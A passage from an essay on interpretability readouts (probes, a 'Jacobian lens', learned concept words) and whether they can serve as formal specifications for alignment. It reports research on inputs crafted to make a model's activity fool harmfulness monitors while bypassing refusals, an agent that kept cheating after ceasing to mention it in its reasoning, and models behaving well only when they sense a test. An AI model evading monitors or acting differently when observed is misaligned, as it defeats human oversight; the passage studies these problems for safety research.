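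The autoencoders were useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, which distinguished the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed differences like this before training the probe, which might otherwise have learned some of them. The webcam system that learned about button presses had the same problem with its labels, and the probe's success also depended on people noticing what else the labels matched.

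This is the best evidence so far that a readout can match people's judgments about unfamiliar cases. But the test requests were unfamiliar in their wording, and their labels were not in dispute. A request that reasonable people would disagree about is more like the vat-grown strawberry, and we can't infer how the probe would classify it from near-perfect agreement on clear cases.

### From a topic to a fact

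Most of these tests concern what a text is about. A direction for "strawberry" will probably be active on the sentence "The strawberries have run out." But the strawberry task needs something that is active only when the model represents "a strawberry is on the plate" as true.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for truth inside language models without any labels. They used the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Let $p(x)$ be the value that a candidate probe gives to a statement $x$. Their method searches for a probe that minimises the average of

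$$\left[p(x)-(1-p(\neg x))\right]^2+\min\{p(x),p(\neg x)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two values add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving every statement 0.5. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 have a total penalty of 0.01, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 have 0.25. The resulting probe agreed fairly well with the facts.

Hänni, writing for a small research team, generalised the idea. Researchers would write down the relations that a concept must satisfy, then search the network for features that satisfy them. This requires less of people than labelling examples, because they only need to know how the concept behaves. Preferences, for instance, should be transitive, so a model that prefers a plum to a strawberry and a strawberry to a grape should also prefer the plum to the grape. Of the experiments Hänni described, only those that predated the framework had been run at the time.

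Many things can satisfy the same relations. Hänni notes that some convoluted meaning will probably fit any list of statements, and hopes that searching only among a network's useful features will exclude most such meanings. But ranking lotteries by the average of any quantity satisfies the usual axioms for preferences, so a search for what an AI wants might instead find how many strawberries it expects to see. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary features, not only truth, can satisfy the conditions in Burns's method. The relations narrow the search, but people still have to check what it finds.

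### Concepts that a model can put into words

Anthropic's researchers introduced another tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It lists the words that a model's activity inclines it to say, now or later. They changed the activity slightly at one layer $\ell$ and position $t$, calculated the effect on the final layer at that position and every later one, $t'$, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

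$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix of average effects, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

When Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered. They swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, and the model answered "Rugby". In another test, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed "orange". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the thoughts that people can describe and control, unlike the processing that keeps them upright. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

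The lens captures only a small part of a model's representation of a concept. The researchers recorded the model's activity after the prompt "Tell me about" a given concept, subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts, and measured how much of the remaining variance the lens directions could explain. The median was 6–7%. But this part affected the model's answers more than the rest did. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%.

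The model also uses the remaining 93%. In one test it correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens unless the researchers asked about the tense. So a designer who does not find "harm" in the lens cannot conclude that harm played no part in the model's plan. The basic lens also covers only concepts that are a single token. It has no entry for "a strawberry on this plate" or "do not destroy the world", though the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.

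John Hewitt and colleagues teach a language model a new word, as Hewitt explains in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*. They freeze the network and train only the list of numbers that represents the new word, until a request for "a ~concept answer" produces answers like a given set of examples. Then they ask the model what the word means. To check its description, they put it in place of the new word in a fresh request and see whether the model behaves the same way.

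In one experiment, the examples for the new word were single-sentence answers. Gemma 3 4B listed "lack" among the word's synonyms, which the researchers at first took for a mistake. But when they asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", the model named the ingredients in a few clipped words. Explicitly asking for a single sentence did not produce the same terse tone. "Lack" also had some of this effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hewitt calls such terms machine-only synonyms.

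### Readouts under optimisation

A readout used only to observe a model is under little optimization pressure. If developers make the readout a goal or train against it, optimization favors exploiting the readout's mistakes, as it does with a model judge.

Luke Bailey and colleagues reported in 2024 that attackers could choose inputs that made a model's activity look harmless to the classifiers monitoring it. Against probes for harmfulness, the attacks could often reduce the share of harmful cases detected from 100% to 0%, while still getting past the model's refusals 90% of the time. The attackers could calculate how each change to the input would affect the probe, which an ordinary user cannot do. A developer who trained a model against a probe would make the same calculation at every training step.

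Steering is a smaller example. Wu and colleagues found that pushing harder along a concept's direction always made the model worse at following the instruction. In earlier layers, the text at first contained more of the concept and then less. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage". The direction represents the concept at the strengths that occur in ordinary text, but not far beyond them. A redirected search would try to maximise the internal score for "strawberry", so it would favour whatever produced activity far outside that range.

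Anthropic's researchers tested a kind of training that does not directly optimize the readout. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it only on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it on other tasks without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model took the role of an agent that had faked a software bug and had to report on its work. Its dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In a set of role-plays with hidden orders to deceive the user, it fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

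After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" ranked higher in the lens. When the researchers removed the directions for such words from the model's activity, the first score went back up to 0.22 and the second to 0.23. So the concepts that the lens displayed accounted for much of the training's effect, which is what a designer would want from a readout. But the researchers rewarded the reflections, not what the lens showed. If developers rewarded a model for having "honest" in its lens, it might learn to have the word there and deceive people anyway, much as OpenAI's coding agent kept cheating after it stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

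The lens can also help people judge whether a model's good behaviour in a test is real. Before some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and removing them sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This use requires that nobody has trained the model to produce acceptable lens readings.

### Whether a readout is a formalisation

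A direction in Gemma 2 9B consists of 3,584 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 57,000 bits, far less than the 2.3 million in the invented example of a safe reward. The list is this short only because the network computes the activity that the direction is applied to. Together with a threshold and the frozen network, the direction is a formal specification in the same literal sense as a frozen model judge. It defines the concept by the model's activity instead of its answers, but this definition is no easier to reason about.

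However, a direction takes little compute to check, so developers can apply it to every token a model writes. They can also compare the directions for "harm" and "illegal" to see how far the network separates them, and remove one to learn what depends on it. They can do none of this with a verdict in words. Sparse autoencoders could make the rule readable by building it from a few labelled features, such as "fruit, and *Fragaria*, and not artificial", but for harmful intent, only the readable version failed on unfamiliar requests.

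Hewitt's learned words come closest to a definition that a person could read. But the definition "lack" is a single word, and nobody reading it would guess that it makes the model write a terse recipe. Putting a description back into the model confirms only that the model interprets it as intended, and people may interpret it differently. Hewitt also acknowledges that researchers do not yet know when models can describe what they have learned.

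### Shared vocabulary and fuzzy concepts

Been Kim, one of Hewitt's co-authors, thinks that such mismatches are a reason to do more interpretability research. Kim's talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023) compares people and machines to speakers of two languages whose vocabularies only partly overlap. The Korean word *jeong*, for example, means a non-romantic affection, somewhere between liking and love, that takes time to grow. Foreigners have to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it fully. Kim argues that people will likewise have to learn new concepts from machines before the two can agree on values.

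Kim blames earlier failures of interpretability on the assumption that humans and models share a vocabulary. For years, researchers explained image classifiers by highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered. In 2018, Kim and colleagues scrambled a trained network's weights, making its predictions random, and the highlighted pictures hardly changed.

Kim's team tested the alternative in chess, using AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activity that were stronger along the lines of play it chose than along those it rejected, and threw out 96% of them because another program could not learn from them. Grandmasters then tried some positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and went on to new positions that used the same concepts. They all did better the second time, some by a wide margin, though a few of the concepts were too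 hard for any of them. In one example, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two lesser pieces, with no immediate gain, to weaken its opponent's position in the long run.

This is good evidence that people can learn a concept from a network's activity even when nobody had a word for it. In chess, people can check whether a new concept is an improvement, because better moves win more games. Someone who learned a model's concept of "harm" would have no similar test to show that it was better than their old one and not just different.

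Others doubt that there is a definite concept to learn. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* accepts that a model will have concepts corresponding to what people care about, but warns that they could be very fuzzy. In that case, Wentworth's redirected search would have no clear target. Smith and colleagues are unsure whether networks contain any of the "true concepts" that sparse autoencoders were supposed to find. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of more basic concepts, or that it may depend on the values of whoever labelled the data.

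They found it hard to reconcile that last explanation with the probe's success on unfamiliar requests. The probe may combine a large number of concepts, each slightly informative, into a direction that works but doesn't correspond to anything the network uses as a unit. This hardly matters for a monitor that flags suspicious requests, but it does matter if the probe's score becomes a goal, because a search could raise the score through whichever concept was easiest to supply, just as red paint can raise a strawberry's score.
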